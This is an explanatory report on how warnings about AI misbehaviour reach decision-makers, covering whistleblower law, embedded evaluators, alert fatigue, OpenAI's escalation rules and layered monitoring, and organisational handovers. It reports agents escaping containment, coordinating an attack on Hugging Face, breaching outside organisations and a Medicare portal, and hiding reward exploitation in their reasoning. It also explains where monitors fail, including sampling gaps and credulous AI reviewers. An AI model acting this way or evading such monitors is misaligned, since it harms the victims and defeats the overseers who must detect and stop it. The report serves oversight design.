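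The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They have to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A warning can then reach the board without relying on each manager to pass it on. But quarterly briefings are much too slow for an attack in progress.

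The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to notice a problem may fall outside it. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Few early signs look that serious, and the notes about a missing file that OpenAI's agents left in May did not.

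European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go public. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

Legal protection doesn't make reporting safe. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where federal law can give a whistleblower part of the money the government recovers. SB 53 offers no such reward.

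Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies whose staff used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. As on Edmondson's hospital wards, more reports were a good sign. The study could not show that the systems caused the difference, because companies that encourage reporting may be better run in other ways.

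An official who receives a warning can do more than an auditor, but usually acts later. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's use of ChatGPT. When OpenAI didn't provide it, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to hand it over in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Eight months after the attack, the commissioner still had no guarantee of seeing the documents.

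### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a faster route for warnings. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work alongside staff can hear early concerns in casual conversation, and have no bonus that depends on the launch date.

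OpenAI's treatment of METR that summer shows how much an independent investigation depends on its terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said that a proper investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

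OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research into its offices for six days in total. They could read the agents' logs only there, and the agreed scope was the week of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice. The team learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. There were more than 1,000 very long transcripts and little time, so the team relied on AI models to help read them. METR's Hjalmar Wijk found those models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

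The investigation's scope mattered more than its hours. It excluded the warnings of May and June and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, argued that this attack was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication of their report and would use the experience to improve future investigations. The company deserves credit for letting outsiders in, since no law required it to. But investigators who need another invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies.

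Amodei does not think voluntary arrangements are enough. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model, as American regulators can with aircraft (The Decoder). Such an agency could stop a release if an executive ignored a warning, whereas a voluntary evaluator could only object and perhaps publish its findings.

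### The October dismissals

Working closely with outside evaluators also raises the question of what employees may tell them. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, and the two sides disagree on almost every important point.

OpenAI's investigation reportedly began after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the company suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, some of which reportedly used disappearing messages. OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the three described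 in their public letter, but has not published the details.

The researchers deny breaking any rules and say they were not the source of the September article (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

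OpenAI may have had good reason to worry about confidentiality, because model designs are valuable and disappearing messages make it harder for an employer to check what someone shared. But the researchers worked on keeping models' reasoning visible, so to understand the researchers' concern, an outside safety expert may have needed the design details that OpenAI wanted to protect. Nobody outside the company can weigh these claims without seeing the messages.

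SB 53 would probably not have resolved the matter, because its list of protected recipients includes officials and certain colleagues but not researchers at outside nonprofits. An employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator therefore has less legal protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even if the evaluator works in the same office and is better able to understand the concern.

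The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". OpenAI's research leaders answered that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns, that critical debates about safety happen there every day, and that they remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and interviews by Milliken and her colleagues suggest that many will say less.

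The three addressed their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups (Financial Express). The public reply came from the research leaders, who are part of management. The board committee could ask an independent reviewer to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential details. The letter also asked for clear procedures for working with outsiders. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor, and whom to ask when unsure, would protect both OpenAI's designs and employees who want to report a problem.

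## How can a monitoring team keep up with its alarms?

Even in a company with honest managers and good reporting channels, a warning can go unread because it arrives with many others. Large AI developers run far more agents than people could watch, so they use software to pick out the runs a person should review. Serious cases are rare, so even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

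### A thousand alerts for ten real cases

Suppose that a developer's models carry out one million runs a day, and that 10 of them contain something serious. Its monitor catches 99% of the serious cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it raises

(10 × 0.99) + (999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 10 + 1,000 = 1,010

alerts, and only about 1% of them are real. At five minutes each, they take about 84 hours to review. If a reviewer can manage six hours of careful reading in a shift, 14 people have to work every day, including weekends, which requires a team of about 20.

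| Change | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day | Serious cases the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 1% | 84 | One every 10 days |
| Twice as many reviewers | 1,010 | 1% | 84, shared by twice as many people | One every 10 days |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 110 | 9% | 9 | One every 10 days |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but the monitor catches only 90% of serious cases | 109 | 8% | 9 | One a day |
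| Software sorts the alerts by severity | 60 urgent, 950 routine | 15% of urgent, 0.1% of routine | 36 | One every 10 days |

Extra reviewers shorten the queue, but they don't make the alerts more informative. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps far more, because false alarms make up nearly all of the work. But the easiest way to cut it is to make the monitor less sensitive. In the fourth row, the team saves 75 hours a day but misses ten times as many serious cases.

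The last row applies if the software puts nine of the ten serious cases in the urgent group. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each urgent alert and one minute on each routine one. This is a good use of their time, but it still leaves almost one serious case a day in the routine pile, where nobody expects to find it.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they probably make more when real cases are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If alert reviewers also missed 30%, they would wrongly close three of the ten real alerts, and the developer would catch about 69% of serious cases instead of 99%. Reading an agent's log is a different task from searching a picture, so the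 reviewers' actual miss rate could be higher or lower.

### What hospitals and control rooms have found

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for longer than anyone else. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89% of them false.

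Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when their patients' monitors had produced more of these alarms in the previous two hours. This fits alarm fatigue, though nurses may also reasonably learn that a particular patient's monitor is unreliable.

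The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents in reports from January 2009 to June 2012, and patients died in 80 of them. Reporting was voluntary, so the real number was probably higher.

Hospitals can remove many alarms without buying better monitors. Whalen and colleagues (2014) described a heart unit at Boston Medical Center where staff changed the default limits and silenced alarms that nobody needed to act on. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

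Industrial control rooms set limits on how many alarms one person should handle. A widely used guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and describes more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, operators should face no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes.

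The 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, illustrates why these limits exist. In the 11 minutes before it, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated, found that there were too many alarms and that staff had given too many of them high priority.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. At that rate per person, the invented AI developer with 1,010 alerts a day would need seven people on duty at all times, twice as many as it would need to get through the 84 hours of reading. If it cut its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, one person at a time would be enough.

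These limits apply only roughly to AI alerts. An operator can often see within a few seconds that a tank is overfilling, but someone responding to an AI alert may need half an hour to work out why an agent opened a file. The safe rate for AI alerts could therefore be much lower than one every ten minutes, and nobody has established what it is.

The danger of a sudden flood of alarms carries over better. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had raised one alert per agent, reading them separately at five minutes each would have taken about 58 hours. Software that groups related alerts into one case would save most of that time and show a responder the most worrying fact, that hundreds of agents were doing the same thing.

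Hospitals can also measure false alarms more easily, because a nurse can look at the patient. A reviewer at an AI developer often never learns whether an alert was real. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so a false-alarm rate calculated from closed alerts may be too high. A manager who relied on that rate might turn down a monitor that was working well.

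### Backlogs in security teams

Many corporate security teams, whose work is closer to AI monitoring, don't keep up with their alerts. A survey by Dropzone AI found that teams never investigate 55% of security alerts and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Dropzone sells AI tools for this work, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

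ProjectDiscovery, a security company, asked teams about vulnerability findings, which are reports of possible flaws in their systems. At firms with 5,000 or more employees, nearly half of the teams close or postpone findings without fully checking them, mostly for lack of time (Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026)). False alarms don't justify this, since 57% of the teams that skip checks said that at least three-quarters of the findings they do check turn out to be real.

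Adding detectors may have made things worse. Teams with five or more sources of findings were almost twice as likely to close findings unchecked as teams with one or two. Half of all respondents thought hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem. These are opinions, and companies with many sources may simply be larger and messier, but the responses support fixing the flow of alerts before adding staff to read them.

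Over half of security leaders admitted to the practice, compared with about a third of the practitioners who do the checking. This is the opposite of what happens when staff soften bad news as they report it upward. At these companies, many leaders know about the unchecked findings and accept the risk.

Automating the review doesn't always help. According to ITPro, British firms were the most likely to use AI in security operations but investigated the smallest share of their alerts. Brett Candon, a Dropzone vice-president, blamed tools that work only when someone is there to ask them questions.

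### When there is no alarm to miss

A team with no backlog will still miss whatever its monitors don't cover. During Anthropic's hacking evaluations in 2026, its models broke into three organisations' systems. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, told its testing partner Irregular and started notifying the victims on 27 July, and announced the breaches on 30 July. A Google model's breach in May became public only when Google confirmed it in September. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

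Most of the starting dates are known only to the month, so the delays are ranges.

| Case | From event to discovery by the developer | From event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest breach | 85–114 days | 91–120 days, to the public |
| Google | Unclear | 93–152 days, to the public |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 32–91 days | 72–101 days, to the government |

The delays have different causes. Google's delay includes any time it spent investigating before it confirmed the breach, so it may have known much earlier. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report the Medicare case after learning of it, and better monitoring would not have shortened that time. Anthropic went public six days after its discovery, so nearly all of its delay came before anyone there knew.

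Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the breached organisations had noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic's staff had not been ignoring a queue of alerts about them.

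But the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. Anthropic then started looking, halted its hacking evaluations on 23 July because of suspicious transcripts, and had identified all three breaches by 24 July. It could have found the first breach in April or May with the same three-day search. Anthropic conceded that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

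The breaches took place in only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so checking a small sample is risky. A tool that reads a random 5% of runs has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of reading at least one of those six. To have a 90% chance, it would need to read about a third of the runs. It would take less work to look for any internet traffic from machines that should have had none.

Outsiders caught one part of this. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. That was fast by the standards of these cases, but the package had already run on 15 real systems.

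### OpenAI's new escalation rules

In August 2026, OpenAI set out new rules for what should happen after someone or something raises an alert. Some were already in force and others were still planned.

OpenAI is tying escalation to the severity of the behaviour. It lists three kinds of behaviour that may indicate misalignment: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The finished framework will state which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each severity level requires. A reviewer who sees agents leaving notes for one another would then not have to decide whether the behaviour is strange enough to report.

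OpenAI plans to name the responding teams and specify who may pause or restart an activity, which would fill another gap. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders faced several such decisions that the company's rules did not clearly settle.

The remaining rules set the two 30-minute limits. The first is a target for notifying staff. The second is a deadline for ruling out a severe alert. If responders have not conclusively shown by then that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

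The time allowed for notification starts when a monitor detects a problem, which may be some time after the problem begins. By late October, OpenAI was moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. If a check, a notification and a decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent would have 90 minutes before anyone had to stop it. An agent can do a lot in that time, though it is far less than the 11 days between the agents' first escape and the alert that exposed them in July.

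### Why a default pause helps new responders

When runs pause by default, a dangerous run stops even if the responder isn't sure about it. Suppose an inexperienced responder recognises five of the nine real cases among the 60 urgent alerts in the example above and is unsure about the other four. Those four runs would continue if someone had to prove there was a danger before stopping them, whereas a default pause would stop all nine until someone proved they were safe.

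With a rule that sets when to pause, a newcomer also needs less confidence and standing to speak up. Telling a senior researcher "I think your experiment is dangerous" invites an argument that the newcomer will probably lose. It is easier to say that half an hour has passed, nobody has explained the alert, and the rule now requires a pause. On the evening before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Morton Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe.

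The rule helps much less when a responder is confident and wrong. Someone who believes that odd traffic is a normal part of a hacking test may close the alert within five minutes, so the default never applies. Whether the rule prevents this depends on how strictly people interpret "conclusively". A developer could require a second person to agree before anyone closes a severe alert, although that would need more staff.

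The drawback is that some harmless runs get paused. Of the 60 urgent alerts, 51 are false. Experienced responders who could clear 80% of those in time would pause about 10 harmless runs a day, while newcomers who could clear only half would pause about 25. Inexperience would then lead to lost computing time instead of missed incidents.

If a pause costs $100,000 and prevents $20 million of harm when the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 0.5%. In the example, that chance is 15% for urgent alerts and 0.1% for routine ones, so pausing is worthwhile only for the urgent ones. A default pause therefore makes sense only if the alerts are sorted fairly well, because nobody has to prove anything about a dangerous case that is sorted as routine.

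Frequent pauses could also undermine the rule. Researchers who lose a night's work every week will complain, and responders may start to accept weaker proof that an alert is false. OpenAI could check for this by tracking whether responders clear a growing share of severe alerts in the last few minutes, particularly before a launch.

Pausing one evaluation disrupts a company much less than pausing its main training runs. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its security, resuming on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*). In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow the release of its models. Few on-call responders would decide alone at night to pause the main training runs, which is a good reason to specify in advance who can.

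### What has changed since August

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's expanded monitoring. The system works in layers. Checks that use few resources cover a lot of activity, and those that use more cover only what looks suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains how an alert moves through the system.

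Small programs called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They are set to miss little, so they raise many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If these look suspicious, an investigating agent reads the rest of the record and can run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's record with network logs and past incidents before deciding whether to call a person. For the most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, monitoring skips the probes and starts with the AI reviewer.

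The layers reduce the number of alerts the team has to review. If a second check removed 90% of the false alarms in the example and kept 95% of the real ones, the 1,010 alerts would become about 110. But the layers may share a weakness, since several of them are AI models reading the same transcript, and an agent that gives a convincing innocent explanation could persuade them all. Comparing the agent's explanation with network logs is probably the most valuable step, because the logs show where its traffic went, unless the agent can also tamper with them.

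OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. This sample can reveal frequent misses but not rare ones. If the probes missed 100 cases a day, the sample would include about five of them. If they missed one case every ten days, as in the first example, it would include one about every 200 days.

OpenAI reports that high-priority security alerts now typically reach people within 15 minutes, compared with a target of 30 minutes in August, and that some critical alerts can pause a run automatically. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. On 19 July, by comparison, responders took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping the evaluation.

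The September case is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would find. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and no independent check of it was published. But the September case was only one, partial success, because the automatic stop that should have followed the alert did not work. Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

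In November, OpenAI introduced a more reliable way to stop a run. Its Control Room gives each research job an identity number and checks that the job still has permission to continue each time it requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If the Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so an agent can't escape control by crashing it, but an accidental breakdown would also stop research across the company.

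Control Room shortens only the last step. It doesn't help responders decide whether to stop a job, and cutting off a model's output doesn't remove a program the agent has already left on someone else's server.

Coverage has improved too. According to The Tribune, OpenAI now monitors all of its internal use of Codex, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which the model matches or exceeds GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors most of the work of somewhat weaker models. When people outside the company use its models, the monitors do not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. They can pause a conversation for the user to review, and business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that a flag means only that somebody should look, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, so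 customers who receive the alerts also have to deal with false alarms.

The number of alerts could fall even if models were still misbehaving. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their training tasks while hiding this in their reasoning. If training penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. OpenAI therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged when these monitors flag a training sample. This keeps the alerts more trustworthy, but the flagged behaviour can still earn a reward.

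### Staffing the shifts

Software can reduce the number of alerts, but people still have to judge the hard ones. The usual recommendations are to mix expertise on each shift, write down the criteria for closing an alert, run drills with planted cases, and reserve time for review. Only some have been tested, mostly in other fields.

Mixing expertise on a monitoring team is reasonable advice, but there is no direct evidence for it. OpenAI's message board was hard to interpret without knowing about security, model behaviour and evaluations, and few people know all three. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person can cover perhaps 35. Having all three kinds of expert on every shift would take about 15. A smaller developer could keep one responder on duty and the other specialists on call, provided that they respond when called.

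Written criteria have a better but mixed record. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario did the same, the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). One possible reason for the smaller drop is that some of the Ontario staff ticked the boxes without changing what they did. A monitoring team's criteria should specify what evidence is enough to close an alert, such as a log showing that the traffic never left the sandbox. "Looks like normal test behaviour" should not be enough. The criteria should also include a line for cases that fit none of them.

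The most relevant evidence supports drills with planted cases. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. This measures how many threats screeners catch and keeps them used to seeing them. In a 2007 follow-up to their experiment with rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the number of targets people missed later. A monitoring team could mix recorded or invented incidents into its queue in the same way. Adding ten a day would raise the share of real-looking cases in the example from 1% to 2%.

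OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its sandboxes. Those tests cover the software and the containment. A drill for staff should test whether the page wakes someone on a Sunday night, whether that person understands the alert, and whether they press the button. It should include enough planted cases to give a useful estimate of the team's success rate. If a team catches 14 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If it catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63–76%.

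Protected review time is mostly untested, but there is a strong mathematical argument for it. When alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait for a single reviewer is roughly

review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, an alert waits 20 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 45 minutes at 90%, and 95 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers sharing a queue do better, but waits still rise steeply as they approach full capacity. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of their shift may be tempted to give them other work, and would then make a 30-minute target impossible to meet.

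A developer could test most of these measures on itself with fairly little effort. To find out whether mixed shifts work better, for example, it could plant the same kinds of cases in the queues of mixed and single-discipline shifts and compare how many each catches. Reliably detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% in the share caught would take about 120 cases for each type of shift, or less than a month at ten planted cases a day.

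## How can warnings survive departures and reorganisations?

A monitoring team can clear every alert on time and still lose track of a concern that one person was following by hand, if that person leaves or the team merges with another and nobody else takes it on. Chemical plants and nuclear sites try to prevent this by reviewing a reorganisation for safety before it happens. Hospitals have tested a standard way of handing over patients, which is simpler and has much stronger evidence behind it. AI developers appear to have no duty to do either.

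### Reviewing a reorganisation before it happens

Management of change is a required safety review before a company alters its equipment, procedures, staffing or structure. Engineers are used to reviewing equipment changes, since replacing a pump with a different model can affect everything connected to it. The 2003 guidance *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the same idea to staffing and structure. HSE had found that companies often analysed organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to their plant, sometimes with fatal results.

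HSE's example is a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, which killed five employees. Workers were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. Because of a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had organised the job, and they reported to an overworked manager. A review of who would supervise hazardous cleaning after the reorganisation, and whether they had the time and experience, could have exposed both problems.

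HSE's guidance is not compulsory, but operators of British nuclear sites are legally bound by a licence condition on organisational capability, reproduced in *LC 36*, an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). An operator must maintain enough money and people to run its site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify these changes by their importance and document why they are safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume.

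Operators usually sort changes into four categories, according to ONR's *Organisational change* (2024). The most serious changes need ONR's agreement, and ONR expects at least 20 working days' notice of those in the second category. The rest go into a register that inspectors can sample.

ONR wants operators to choose the category by asking what could happen if they planned or carried out the change badly, before counting any precautions. Otherwise, a manager could call a merger low-risk because of safeguards that nobody has designed yet. ONR also warns against "salami slicing", where a company splits a major reorganisation into small changes that each look harmless.

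### The review, step by step

Suppose an AI developer is merging its safety evaluation and monitoring teams, and the safety lead who runs the evaluation team has resigned. ONR's guidance would require a review because several changes are happening in the same area and people's responsibilities are shifting. It would not normally require one just to replace her with someone similar.

The developer first lists every safety duty the two teams carry out. HSE wants this list to include emergency roles and other work outside people's main jobs. Job descriptions won't show all of this work, so the reviewers have to ask staff what they actually do. The reviewers then match each duty to a named person before and after the merger.

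| Duty | Before | After | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve test environments run by contractors | Safety lead | Nobody | The duty has no owner |
| Pause an evaluation at the weekend | Safety lead | On-call responder | The responder lacks the necessary system access |
| Recheck a sample of closed alerts | Senior monitor | The same person, who now also manages eight more people | The monitor no longer has time |
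| Help researchers interpret odd transcripts | Safety lead, informally | Nobody | No job description mentions it |

The next step is to assess the transition separately from the final structure. A sensible structure can still be dangerous to introduce, because staff have to learn new jobs and rewrite procedures while doing their existing work. HSE suggests testing the plan against realistic emergencies. The developer could work through a severe alert at 3 a.m. on the second Sunday after the merger, checking who is paged, who decides what to do and whether that person can stop the run.

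The old arrangements should stay in place until the new ones work. HSE advises companies not to cut staff or reorganise before completing the necessary safety actions. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide from the British nuclear industry, describes two ways to do this. In "shadow working", staff try out the new arrangements before the company fully adopts them. At a "hold point", the change stops until there is clear evidence that it is safe to continue.

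The developer could send alerts to both the old and the new responders for four weeks. But each group might assume that the other was handling an alert, so one group needs to have primary responsibility, and everyone needs to know the date it passes to the other.

Finally, the developer reviews the change. HSE suggests doing this six months to a year later, because some effects appear slowly, and being prepared to reverse the decision. The developer has to start measuring before the merger to have something to compare the results with. Useful measures would include how long responders take to decide on a severe alert and how many concerns are past their deadline.

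The argument for these reviews rests mainly on accidents, such as the one at Longford, and on the experience of people who manage hazardous sites. HSE and the Safety Directors Forum do not compare accident rates at similar sites with and without the reviews. They are a sensible precaution, but nobody knows how many accidents they prevent.

### What hospitals learned about handovers

When hospital doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, the incoming doctor cannot act on a worrying test result they never hear about. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a structured handover called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver.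 In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard so that the outgoing doctor can correct mistakes.

Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised handovers in role plays and got feedback from senior doctors who watched them work. The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, took six months to introduce the programme, and then counted errors again over the same months of the year. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions.

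| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. That is about one fewer error per 18 admissions and one fewer case of preventable harm per 71. Oral handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no separate control group, so something else that improved over the same period could explain part of the drop. That is less likely because the hospitals introduced I-PASS in three waves, and the harm that better handovers could not have prevented barely changed. The doctors who classified the incidents also did not know whether each one came from before or after the programme.

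The results also call for caution because those doctors initially agreed on only about 70% of classifications, and three of the nine hospitals saw no statistically significant fall in errors. The study tested the programme as a whole, so it cannot show whether the I-PASS format, the training or the feedback reduced errors.

Later studies confirm that I-PASS can make handovers more complete, but not all of them show better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements measured were still better after 18 months, but there was no significant change in readmissions or in several complications. A 2026 before-and-after audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also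 found improvements in the handovers themselves. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites research that found lasting safety gains in a range of settings, but says the use of I-PASS by more experienced doctors needs further study.

It is also hard to get staff to keep using the format, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the most evident limitation of I-PASS. The paper cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

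A monitoring team could easily adapt I-PASS for its shift changes. For each open alert, the outgoing responder would explain how serious it is, what the agent did, what still needs checking and what would justify a pause. The incoming responder would then summarise the case. I-PASS is weaker evidence for how to handle a resignation, because one conversation may have to cover several years of work and the person leaving may be unreachable the next day.

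### Measures that preserve memory

Several other measures could keep a concern alive after someone leaves. None of them seems to have faced as good a test as I-PASS.

| Measure | What it preserves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Register of open concerns, each with an owner and a deadline | Unfinished work | Indirect: I-PASS includes an action list, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Incident records that explain the reason for each rule | The purpose of a precaution | Kletz's accident histories, but no controlled test |
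| Named deputy | Knowledge and authority when someone is away | Recommended practice, but no figures on results |
| Overlap between the old and new post-holders | Judgement that is hard to write down | Plausible from research on expertise, but no direct test |
| Exit interview that a manager must answer | Concerns the leaver had not recorded | Interviews can uncover unwritten knowledge, but nobody has tested a required answer |

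Exit interviewers should ask about particular cases, as researchers did with the nurses who recognised infections in newborns. For example, they could ask when an ordinary-looking alert last worried the person leaving. "Is there anything else we should know?" is too vague to bring out knowledge that nobody has written down.

How a company responds to concerns raised in an exit interview matters as much as the questions it asks. It could give a named manager 30 days to record what it did about each concern, or why it did nothing. Remaining colleagues should see this response, since they will have to deal with the problem if the manager is wrong.

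Standard procedures seemed to protect the shops Ton and Huckman studied from the effects of turnover. Such procedures are more likely to last if new staff know the reasons for them. A rule against connecting test machines to the internet, for example, should include a short account of the incident that led to it and of what would make the rule unnecessary.

The Safety Directors Forum calls it a "singleton" when an organisation's capability depends on one person. It recommends eliminating singletons by training or recruiting others. It also suggests tracking the number of singletons, vacancies, reorganisations under way and staff new to their roles. An AI developer could compile these figures from its personnel records in an afternoon, and they would show where a single resignation could do the most damage.

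### Three concerns and one departure

The safety lead in the earlier example leaves three concerns unresolved. The first involves an automated check that flags agents for opening files they don't need. A software update made the check raise hundreds of false alarms, so she switched it off and told a colleague in a chat message that she would switch it back on once it was fixed.

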